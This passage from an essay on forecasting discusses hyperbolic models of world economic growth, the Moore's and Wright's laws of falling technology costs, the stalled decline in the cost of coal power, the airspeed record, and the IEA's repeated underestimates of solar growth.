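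If the next jump in speed were as large as the earlier ones, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson describes a doubling time in days and says the evidence only "weakly suggests" it. The sample is tiny, with two changes of economic mode plus a third that he gets by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. *A note on historical economic growth* still calls the paper the main attempt its author knows of to ask whether a faster mode might follow.

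Hanson's model can now be tested against growth since 2000, which he could not do. In the model, the old and new modes are equal in 2020, when the economy's growth rate is the average of theirs, about 5.5 per cent a year. On Roodman's figures, actual growth averaged about 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. The industrial mode fitted the past well but overestimated growth over the next twenty years.

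### More people, more ideas

Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, but his curve does not depend on that or any other explanation. Michael Kremer's 1993 model instead starts from a cause of growth, which is that a larger population finds more ideas. Everybody benefits from each idea because one person's use of it doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

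The model needs one more assumption, which comes from Thomas Malthus. While people lived near subsistence, better techniques soon produced more people instead of richer ones. Population P therefore depended on the level of technique A. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and each idea improves technique by a certain percentage, then the growth rate of A is proportional to P. Because P rises with A, the growth rate of P is proportional to P as well:

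dP/dt = aP²

This is a hyperbola. Garfinkel discusses a more general version, dA/dt = qPᵐAⁿ, where m measures how much extra people help produce new ideas and n measures how much existing knowledge helps. Garfinkel notes that even if old ideas didn't help people find new ones (n = 0), population would still grow hyperbolically, but with weaker feedback.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted such a curve to population, without the theory. They predicted, apparently in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026, that date is five weeks away and the world has a little over 8 billion people. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

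Roodman applies the feedback to the whole economy rather than only to people. In one of his examples, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skill and technology, and produces one unit a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skill doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Investment is four times as large in the next generation, so each input triples from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each input grows sevenfold and output grows 49-fold.

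Standard growth theory rules out explosive growth by assumption. In Robert Solow's models, technology improves at a fixed rate that the economy cannot influence, so growth settles at a steady percentage. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research. When he lets output affect technology in his models, the economies either explode or decay, and under broadly plausible assumptions they usually explode. This can happen even if ideas get harder to find, because a growing economy can pay more people to look for them.

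### Deriving the date

The year in which a hyperbola reaches infinity follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that output Y grows at the percentage rate aYᵇ. Then

dY/dt = aY¹⁺ᵇ

which is Ord's equation with r = 1 + b. Dividing both sides by Y¹⁺ᵇ and integrating from a starting level Y₀ gives

Y⁻ᵇ = Y₀⁻ᵇ − abt

If b is above zero, the left side gets smaller as Y grows, and it reaches zero only when Y is infinite. The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at

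t = 1/(abY₀ᵇ) = 1/(bg₀)

where g₀ = aY₀ᵇ is the growth rate at the start. The number of years left is therefore 1 divided by b times the current growth rate. As b approaches zero, the date recedes without limit.

AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in DeLong's data that doubling the size of the economy multiplied the yearly increase in output by between 2.8 and 3.4, whereas exponential growth would have multiplied it by 2. So b is between 0.5 and 0.75. With b = 0.5, an economy growing by 1 per cent a year would reach infinite output in 200 years.

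Roodman estimates b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks that carry forward, so a plague or an invention in one century changes where the next century starts. He ran it 10,000 times from 10,000 BC, and actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs. Individual runs varied widely. In one set of twenty, one economy exploded before 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000.

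Starting from 2019 instead, Roodman gets a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹. These odds hold only if the model is exactly right, and he doesn't believe it is. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain.

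With b = 0.55, the formula puts infinite output in 2047 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5 per cent a year. Using the actual rate of 3.7 per cent moves the date to about 2068, and using 3 per cent moves it to about 2080. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the date moves one year later every year.

Like Ord, Roodman does not take the infinity literally. A calculus model treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to build and adopt. Natural resources also run down. When he added them to a simulation, output exploded and then collapsed. He still thinks output could become enormous.

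### Crawford's flywheel

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, gives a broader explanation of acceleration. He argues that growth strengthens what produces it, including research budgets, scientific knowledge, factories, communications, market size, and institutions such as universities and banks. Crawford compares the result to a massive flywheel, which hardly moves at first and then becomes difficult to stop. The comparison leaves out the essential part of his argument, which is that the force driving the wheel grows as the wheel speeds up. Under a constant force, the wheel would gain speed only at a constant rate.

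His best evidence is the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, and mills had been grinding grain since antiquity. But early machines bruised the grain or broke down, because threshing requires more precision than wooden parts could provide. Around 1800 one source credited a single workman with almost all the threshing machines in England. Farmers adopted them widely only in the mid-1800s, when machine shops set up for steam engines could make the parts and railways could deliver them.

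Earlier inventors would also have struggled to find capital, patents, newspapers to advertise in, or a postal service to bring orders. The case is convincing evidence that the lack of other inventions can delay an invention for centuries, but it is weaker evidence for a smooth curve. If an invention needs ten things and nine are present, the arrival of the tenth can look like a sudden break. Crawford gives no equation, so his account does not specify how fast growth should rise, and he accepts that some of the causes have reversed.

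### Was growth accelerating before 1700?

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. He fitted an equation like Kremer's, in which the growth rate of population is aPᵇ and P is population, to data from 10,000 BC to 1700, and got a range for b from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth. As he added later data, b did not rise clearly above zero until about 1750.

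The result depends on the method. The data points are unevenly spaced, and when Garfinkel gave more weight to those covering longer intervals, b was clearly above zero for most of the period. That result came mainly from the data point for 10,000 to 5000 BC, and disappeared when he removed it. He also warns against fitting the whole series at once, because a population that stayed constant until 1700 and then grew by a steady 2 per cent would also give a positive b, even though its growth rate had jumped only once.

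Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value. Kremer's result was b = 1, but any b above zero eventually leads to infinity. Roodman added that a badly chosen curve usually leaves errors in the same direction for long stretches, and that Kremer had checked for this. Garfinkel agreed about b and conceded that he had never said what result would have confirmed the hypothesis. Garfinkel's range excludes Kremer's 1 but comes very close to Roodman's 0.55, so it is weak evidence against a smaller positive b, which would still lead to infinity.

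In his reply, Christiano agreed that estimates for the years 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use. An error in the estimate of the ancient population could change whether growth appears to have sped up. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That would leave only tens of thousands of people in 10,000 BC, which is far too few, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same rate gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is believable without any acceleration.

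Christiano thought this removed one piece of evidence for acceleration but left the others. A series of three exponentials has more parameters than a single hyperbola, and he thought it fit the data after 1500 terribly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that even the data after 1500 are partly guesswork.

Garfinkel's positive case for a separate industrial transition relies more on history than on curve-fitting. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. Earlier economies got almost all their energy from plants, as food for muscles or wood for fires, and coal removed that limit. The gap between North and South Korea shows how much institutions alone can hold back growth.

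The difference between Britain and China is hard to reconcile with the view that population size explains nearly everything. Christiano regards it as random variation, since a few centuries is a short delay on a curve of this length. He may be right, but a theory that treats where and when the Industrial Revolution happened as noise can't help much in predicting when the next one will happen. Crawford's account explains the difference better because it includes institutions and infrastructure.

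Two quick tests of whether the Industrial Revolution was on trend had different results. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots doubling time against the size of the economy and, in what it calls a very crude analysis, finds the Industrial Revolution "almost perfectly on trend". Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and found that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its projections. When he repeated the test for the next two data points, 1870 and 1913, output was also above the 90th percentile.

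Roodman's test is the better one. Growth rates in the series differ by a factor of about 100,000, so a burst of growth at twice the usual rate looks small on a chart that shows them all. Plotting growth against size also hides how quickly the economy grew from one size to the next. Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and says that acceleration may well come in episodes.

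The two sides' conclusions are closer than their models suggest. If growth has come in episodes, Garfinkel would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent, depending on the starting assumptions. Christiano summarises what history implies about another acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not". Neither would give much weight to a particular year.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

World output grew by more than 5 per cent a year on average in the 1960s and by around 3 per cent in the 2010s. Slower population growth accounts for about half of that fall. AI Impacts finds that growth has fallen far below the historical trend. Extended forward, the trend in data from 1300 to 1950 reaches infinity in the later 20th century.

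Even before the slowdown, growth was not accelerating in the most advanced economies as it was in the world as a whole. Tom Davidson's report on AI and growth for Open Philanthropy puts their growth in output per person at about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of an increase. Much of the 20th century's rise in world growth must therefore have come from faster population growth and from poorer countries catching up, both of which can end even if people keep finding new ideas.

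Magnus Vinding argues that a new acceleration is unlikely. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), he points out that Roodman's model underestimated nearly all growth from 1600 to 1970 and overestimated all of it from 1980 to 2019, by a margin that generally widened. Random shocks would not produce such long runs of errors in one direction. Roodman reports the same pattern, but says nobody can yet tell whether the slowdown is permanent or a century-long pause. Vinding's objection rules out the date of 2047 but weakens the idea of feedback less, because the feedback could resume if its missing part returned.

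His other reasons vary in strength. Most economists forecast slower growth, but many long-range forecasts are based on recent decades, and the dispute is over whether those decades are a good guide. Electric motors are already about 90 per cent efficient, so nobody can make them ten times more efficient, though people could still build ten times as many. He also wrote that the rapid growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs did not seem to have continued after 2018, but companies have since trained models with vastly more computing power.

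### Replacing people with chips

Iron's growth had no built-in tendency to speed up, because a country with more steel does not need to build its railways faster. One proposed explanation for accelerating growth in world output is that higher output supports more people, who find more ideas, which raise output further. A forecaster can check each step separately.

The first step in this loop failed. Since the 1960s, higher incomes have gone with smaller families, so extra output no longer produces extra people. Rich countries can train a larger share of their people as researchers, but only up to a limit. AI could repair the loop if companies could buy chips and use them to run software that does the work of researchers. A chip factory takes years to build, but less time than the roughly twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person. AI Impacts similarly argues that doubling times much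 below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility unless machines can substitute for human labour.

Davidson concludes that ordinary economic forecasts do not rule out "explosive growth", which he defines as more than 30 per cent a year. He finds a plausible economic argument that sufficiently advanced AI would cause it, but the argument has demanding conditions. AI systems would have to replace researchers, because if they only helped a fixed number of researchers, that number would still limit growth. The supply of chips and electricity would also have to grow quickly, because in Solow's model one important input that grows at a fixed rate can hold back the whole economy. AI companies have begun to measure how much their systems speed up AI research, but this covers only one part of the feedback loop.

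The effect on world output would also depend on how much of the economy AI runs. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in the year 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. In the same discussion, Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. It would add about 5 percentage points to world growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. By then it would have been growing at that speed for years, and anyone watching only world output would have noticed it late.

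## Falling costs of chips, solar panels and coal power

The cost of making one unit of a product is a closer measure of technical progress than iron tonnage or world output, which can both rise even when technology doesn't improve. Researchers have collected inflation-adjusted unit costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and tested how well earlier costs predict later ones.

Unit cost is also an imperfect measure, because a product can change while still being counted as the same unit. Television sets improved a great deal over the decades in which statisticians counted them as the same product, and a transistor in a modern chip differs from the ones shops once sold separately. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses cost anyway, because it allows a comparison between technologies that have nothing else in common.

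### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, later the head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

C = C₀e⁻ᵐᵗ

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a price for solar panels of $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after an average decline of about 10 per cent a year since 1980. With m = 0.10, the price ten years later would be 0.82 × e⁻¹, or about 30 cents per watt. At that rate, the formula has the cost halving about every seven years, regardless of how many panels factories make.

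Wright's law ties cost to experience instead of the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as its manufacturer built more of them. If X is cumulative production, the law is

C = C₁X⁻ʷ

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and w sets how quickly costs fall with experience. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate w at 0.38, which makes modules 23 per cent cheaper with each doubling. If a module costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, it costs $77 at 2,000, $59 at 4,000 and $45 at 8,000. An industry that makes 1,000 a year gets from $100 to $77 in one year, but then needs two years to reach $59 and another four to reach $45. Under Wright's law, costs keep falling by the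 same percentage every year only if production grows exponentially.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied aircraft whose design stayed the same while workers became more skilled, used less material and got better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries, where new designs bring much of the saving. Early studies suggested that costs typically fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production, but Lafond and colleagues think that figure almost certainly reflects a biased choice of examples.

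### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that both laws can hold at once. Suppose that cost falls as C = C₀e⁻ᵐᵗ and that cumulative production grows as X = X₀eᵍᵗ. The equation for production gives the time at which X reaches any particular level:

t = (1/g) ln(X/X₀)

Putting this into the equation for cost gives

C = C₀e^(−(m/g) ln(X/X₀)) = C₀(X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. When both quantities follow exponentials, a cost series that fits one law perfectly also fits the other, so such data cannot show which is right.

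Real data come close to matching Sahal's formula. The table uses estimates by Lafond and colleagues, and its last two columns compare the fall in cost per doubling they measured directly with the fall the formula gives.

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall per doubling, measured | Fall per doubling, Sahal's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% | 45% |
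| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 38% | 39% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% | 23% |
| Beer, Japan | 4% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Aluminium | 2% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 4% | 43% | 5% | 7% |

The formula works for any two exponentials, even unrelated ones. If transistor costs and Japanese beer production had kept to these rates over the same years, transistor costs would have fallen by about 91 per cent with each doubling of Japan's cumulative beer production. Likewise, a close power-law fit between AI performance and the world's cumulative iron production would not show that one affects the other.

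The laws give different predictions when production speeds up or slows down. If a government pays for a sudden increase in solar production, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that the extra production will make no difference. Subsidies meant to make a technology cheaper therefore rely on something like Wright's law being true, and on production causing the lower costs.

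The evidence on what causes costs to fall is mixed. Higher production can lower costs, but lower costs can also raise production, because cheaper products sell better. Companies that expect to sell more may also spend more on research. Lafond and colleagues cite cases in which a technology improved considerably before anyone had produced much of it, which is hard to explain by production experience.

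Wartime production offers a better test, because armies order aircraft and tanks when they need them, regardless of price. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a study of American military products in the Second World War, which found that growing experience and a separate trend over time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. If that is typical, extra production lowers costs, but by less than a simple reading of Wright's law suggests.

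### Testing the laws on past costs

A good fit to past data is easy to get, so researchers test these laws with hindcasts. They make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what followed. Nagy and colleagues did this with six formulas and 62 technologies, most of them chemicals, computer hardware or ways of producing energy. They included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures for the same unit. The longest covered 39 years.

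Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, which had somewhat larger errors over long periods. A formula that used only annual production, on the theory that bigger factories are cheaper to run, did worse over short periods, so past production seems to matter in addition to present scale. A formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted the past well, but its extra parameter had let it fit noise in the data, and its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

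Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. They also grew the further ahead the forecast was, with the square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rising by about 0.025 per year. Using data up to 2009, the researchers forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

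Farmer and Lafond treated costs as a random walk with drift. In this model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year, whereas in a random walk later costs are expected to stay higher than they would have been without the shock.

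They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Each hindcast used only six years of costs, which let them test 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. When they used longer histories, the errors shrank roughly as they should if each technology keeps to its own rate of improvement for decades. This is the strongest evidence in the cost data that extending a trend can work.

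Lafond and colleagues then applied the same method to Wright's law, using 51 of these technologies. They assumed that the forecaster knew future production, which nobody does in practice. Even with that advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. For someone who expects production to keep growing as before, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

### How quickly forecasts go wrong

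The random walk also gives a formula for the likely size of a forecast's error. Let K be the typical size of the yearly shocks (their standard deviation), n the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and t the number of years ahead being forecast.

Over the next t years, t new shocks will add up. If they are independent, so do their variances, which gives K²t. The estimate of the drift is wrong too, because it is an average of n noisy changes, and the variance of such an average is K²/n. A forecast t years ahead multiplies this mistake by t and its variance by t², which gives K²t²/n. The past shocks that distorted the estimate have no connection with the future ones, so the variance of the total error is

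K²(t + t²/n)

The two parts are equal when t = n. If a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, a wrong trend contributes more error than future surprises do.

The next table applies the formula to solar modules, for which K is about 0.15. Each figure is the factor by which the actual cost would typically be higher or lower than the forecast.

| Years ahead | Forecast from 5 past changes | Forecast from 33 past changes |
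|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A short history hardly matters for next year's forecast, but over 20 years it roughly doubles the typical factor.

In the hindcasts, squared errors grew with the horizon about as fast as predicted but were around twice as large as the simple formula implies. One reason is that shocks in successive years tend to go in the same direction, so they cancel out less often than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this, and the predicted errors then matched the actual ones at nearly every horizon. But they had chosen its value, 0.63, to produce that match. When they estimated it from the individual cost series, the average was only about 0.25. The evidence is therefore stronger for how the errors grow than for why they are so large.

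Technologies also tended to improve slightly less than forecast over horizons longer than about 11 years, although few of the series were long enough to test this. The technologies that improved fastest were the hardest to predict. Typical yearly shocks were about 10 per cent for a technology whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.1 a year, and about 40 per cent for one that improved five times as fast.

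For solar modules in 2030, the full method gives a middle forecast of about 15 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from about 2 cents to more than a dollar. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent, so a continued fall in cost is much more likely than a reversal. But the range is very wide for a technology with more than three decades of data, and a planner who used only the middle figure would be far too confident.

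### Smooth totals from uneven production

Cumulative production follows an exponential more closely than annual production does, which is part of the reason why the two laws are so hard to separate. Lafond and colleagues worked out how much smoother it is. Suppose that annual production grows at an average rate g, and that its yearly growth varies randomly around this average with variance σ². Cumulative production then grows at the same average rate, but the variance of its growth is only about

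σ² tanh(g/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between 0 and 1 for positive numbers, and it almost equals its argument when the argument is small. Adding up therefore always removes some of the variation, and it removes the most for industries that grow slowly.

Pig iron is an extreme case because world output grew slowly, by about 2.6 per cent a year on average from 1910 to 2025. At that rate, a typical swing of 9 percentage points in the growth of annual output changes the growth of the cumulative total by only about 1 point. Transistor production grew so fast that more than half of each swing would still appear in the growth of its cumulative total. The estimate for iron is only a rough guide, since iron's booms and slumps lasted for years and were not independent shocks, but it explains how the Great Depression could disappear from the cumulative curve.

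A smooth curve of cumulative iron production is therefore no evidence that a steady process drives the industry, because adding up yearly output smooths almost any production history. For the same reason, cumulative curves from unrelated industries often look alike.

Cumulative production grows so smoothly that Wright's law is also hard to test, because measuring the effect of production on cost requires production to vary around its trend. The usual method compares the level of cost with the level of cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues found that this method showed a standard warning sign of a spurious correlation in about half of their series, so they compared yearly changes in the two quantities instead.

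### Why coal power stopped getting cheaper

The cost of a transistor fell by 39 per cent a year for almost four decades, or about a hundred-million-fold in total. Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and were about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013. In both cases companies kept finding new ways to make the product. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential in chips as a series of overlapping S-curves, each from a different innovation. Chip makers also used Moore's law to plan their research, so the forecast may have helped bring about the progress it predicted. Meanwhile, the cost of building a chip factory doubled about every four years, which chip makers could afford only because their market was growing fast.

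The cost of coal-fired electricity also fell for most of the 20th century. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. In 2006 money, a kilowatt-hour cost about 30 cents in 1902 and 3 cents in 1970. Someone in 1970 who extended this 68-year trend would have predicted a cost of less than 1 cent in 2006. The actual cost was nearly 5 cents.

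The researchers divided each change among its causes:

| Cause | 1902–1970, cents per kWh | 1970–2006, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of plants | −15.0 | 0.0 |
| Running plants closer to full capacity | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Cost of building plants | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Transport of coal | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Energy in each pound of coal | +1.0 | +0.2 |
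| Interest rates | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

About four fifths of the fall in cost before 1970 came from improving efficiency and running plants closer to full capacity, both of which have limits. The earliest plants turned less than 3 per cent of the energy in coal into electricity. The average reached about a third by 1960 and stayed there, because hotter and higher-pressure steam required more expensive materials for ever smaller gains. The trend in total cost still looked excellent in 1970, but the largest cause of the decline had already stopped contributing. An engineer could have seen this by examining the components of the cost, but it was not visible in the total.

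Most of the rise in the cost of coal power after 1970 came from more expensive plants. New laws required pollution-control equipment, and plants took longer to build, but much of the increase remains unexplained. McNerney and colleagues argue that the cleaner plants were almost a different product. They compare the plants to Ford's Model T, whose cost followed Wright's law closely until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars.

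Fuel limits how far the cost of coal power could fall, even if plants became cheap again. The fuel cost of a unit of electricity is the delivered price of coal divided by the energy in the coal and by the plant's efficiency. While efficiency was rising tenfold, it could outweigh almost any change in the price of coal. Once efficiency stopped rising, fuel costs followed the coal market. Between 1968 and 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of coal power by 64 per cent. Coal prices later fell back, so their effect hardly shows in the table's second column.

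Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. Its price since the 1880s is statistically indistinguishable from a random walk with no trend. The reason is less well established. McNerney and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend to coal being traded as a commodity. If everyone could see that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, traders would buy and store it now, and the price would rise at once. Mining methods improved while the easiest seams ran out, and the researchers find it curious that these two effects balanced for 130 years.

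By 2006, fuel made up about half of the cost of coal power. If fuel costs stayed constant while all other costs fell by 10 per cent a year, the total would fall by a third in the first ten years, by 17 per cent in the next ten and by 7 per cent in the ten after that. The total could never fall by more than half, however quickly the other costs fell.

Solar power needs no fuel, so it avoids the most obvious floor of this kind, but some of its costs still behave like those of coal power. A rise in the price of silicon made solar cells more expensive in 2005 and 2006, and the land, wiring and labour for an installation have not become cheaper as fast as the modules. As the cost of modules approaches zero, land, wiring and labour make up more of the total cost and slow its decline.

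### Technologies missing from the databases

The hindcasts show how well trends continue in technologies that researchers chose to measure and that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, American maize and nuclear electricity, because they had not clearly improved over the whole series. Nuclear electricity became about 14 per cent more expensive each year in their data, and for decades experts underestimated its future cost in the United States by a factor of about three.

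They had a sound reason for leaving these out, since they wanted to study technologies that improve. They also report that their main results changed little when they removed various parts of the data. But they selected the technologies using each one's whole series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. A new technology could turn out like nuclear power, and error ranges estimated from the other 53 technologies do not fully include that risk.

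The sample also depends on which data were available. A large part of it consists of price series for chemicals from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop before the 1973 oil crisis. Other series come from published studies of Wright's law, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong bias because researchers had reason to pick products with neat curves. Inventions that never reached the market have no prices to collect. Declining industries are also rare in the data, although they would provide the best test of whether falling production slows progress.

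Reliable measurements of performance exist for about 30 fields of technology, which account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Software and clinical medicine are almost entirely missing. Singh and colleagues sorted 97 per cent of US patents into 1,757 fields and calculated how central each field's patents are in the network of citations between patents. This centrality had predicted the rate of improvement well in the 30 measured fields, so they used it to estimate rates for the others.

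The estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 per cent for software that manages computer networks. The highest estimates are the least tested, because most of them are for software, where hardly anyone has measured performance over a long period.

These rates describe long-term improvement, which Singh and colleagues define by record performance, counting only results that beat all earlier ones. A series of records, like cumulative production, can stop rising but can never fall. They argue that the S-curves other researchers have reported usually describe one component or one company, and disappear when the series covers the whole technology over a long period. Coal plants are a counterexample, at least in the United States, where their average efficiency has been flat for half a century.

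*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025), a chapter for a volume from the Santa Fe Institute's press, brings together a decade of work on these models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in Oxford. The main finding, which INET Oxford states cautiously, is that rates of progress in many technologies persist well enough to be useful for forecasting. The group has since turned to how technologies spread, which Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues study in an August 2026 working paper. INET Oxford also plans to publish data on the energy transition and on how quickly AI tools spread and improve, in a collection that Our World in Data will host.

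## Aircraft speed, solar installation and the end of fast growth

No quantity can grow exponentially for ever. A population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9 per cent a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Forecasters therefore know that growth will slow, but they rarely know when. Anyone who expected in 1970 that the cost of American coal power would keep falling missed the end of the trend, and aircraft speed also stopped rising with little warning. Forecasters can just as easily predict the end decades too early. Solar installation has kept growing despite many predictions that it would level off.

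### The airspeed record

The table shows official speed records for crewed aircraft. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world body for air sports, certifies them.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record, km/h | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston, propeller | 41 | |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston, propeller | 204 | 26% |
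| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston, propeller | 429 | 7.6% |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston, propeller | 709 | 4.7% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston, propeller | 755 | 1.4% |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 | 4.0% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 | 6.2% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 | 6.8% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 | 0.5% |
| 2026 | No new record | | 3,530 | 0% |

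The speed of propeller aircraft followed the upper half of an S-curve. Its growth rate fell steadily because propeller tips move faster than the aircraft and lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. The fastest piston-engined aircraft reached 855 km/h in 2017, only 13 per cent more than in 1939. A forecaster in 1939 who expected aircraft speeds to level off would have been right only for propeller aircraft, because jets were about to replace them.

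The speed record for jets nearly stopped growing without any such warning. It was still rising by almost 7 per cent a year when it reached 3,332 km/h in 1965. Someone that year who extended the average growth since 1913, 5.6 per cent a year, would have predicted more than 90,000 km/h by 2026, over twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) describes the 1976 flight, in which the SR-71 flew at Mach 3.3, or 3.3 times the speed of sound, at about 24.6 kilometres. Heat was one obstacle to going faster. When air at temperature T (measured from absolute zero) comes to rest against an aircraft flying at Mach M, it heats up to roughly

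T(1 + 0.2M²)

At that height the outside air is about −50°C, so the formula gives about 125°C at Mach 2, 430°C at Mach 3.3 and more than 1,000°C at Mach 5. Aluminium weakens well below 430°C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. A jet engine can also burn less fuel before its turbine blades overheat when the air entering it is hotter.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the record to ramjets, which have no compressor and rely on forward speed to squeeze the incoming air. It puts their limit at about 3,500 km/h and adds that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The economic explanation is stronger than the physical one. An uncrewed ramjet test vehicle had already reached Mach 4.3 in the 1950s, and the X-15, a crewed rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at 7,274 km/h in 1967. The difficulty was in building a faster aircraft that took off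 under its own jet power, carried a crew and was worth the money.

Few customers wanted aircraft even as fast as those already built. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and satellites could photograph the same territory without risking a pilot. Airlines bought very few Concordes, which burned a lot of fuel and made a sonic boom over land. An engineer in 1965 could have calculated the heating, but predicting that the speed record would stop rising also required judging what governments and airlines would pay for.

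### Twenty years of low solar forecasts

Investors and ministries use the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the IEA's expectations for solar panels against what happened. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he says that the IEA had assumed in every outlook since 2002 that the sector would "hardly grow or even contract".

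The figures below are for capacity added in a year, in gigawatts (GW).

| Published | Expected additions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2010 | 1 to 5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2018 | A steady decline to 90 GW by 2035 | About 540 GW in 2024, 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2026 | About 600 GW a year from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet known |

The top row comes from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) in Unearthed, which Greenpeace publishes. The 2018 outlook comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), and the IEA's count for 2025 comes from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

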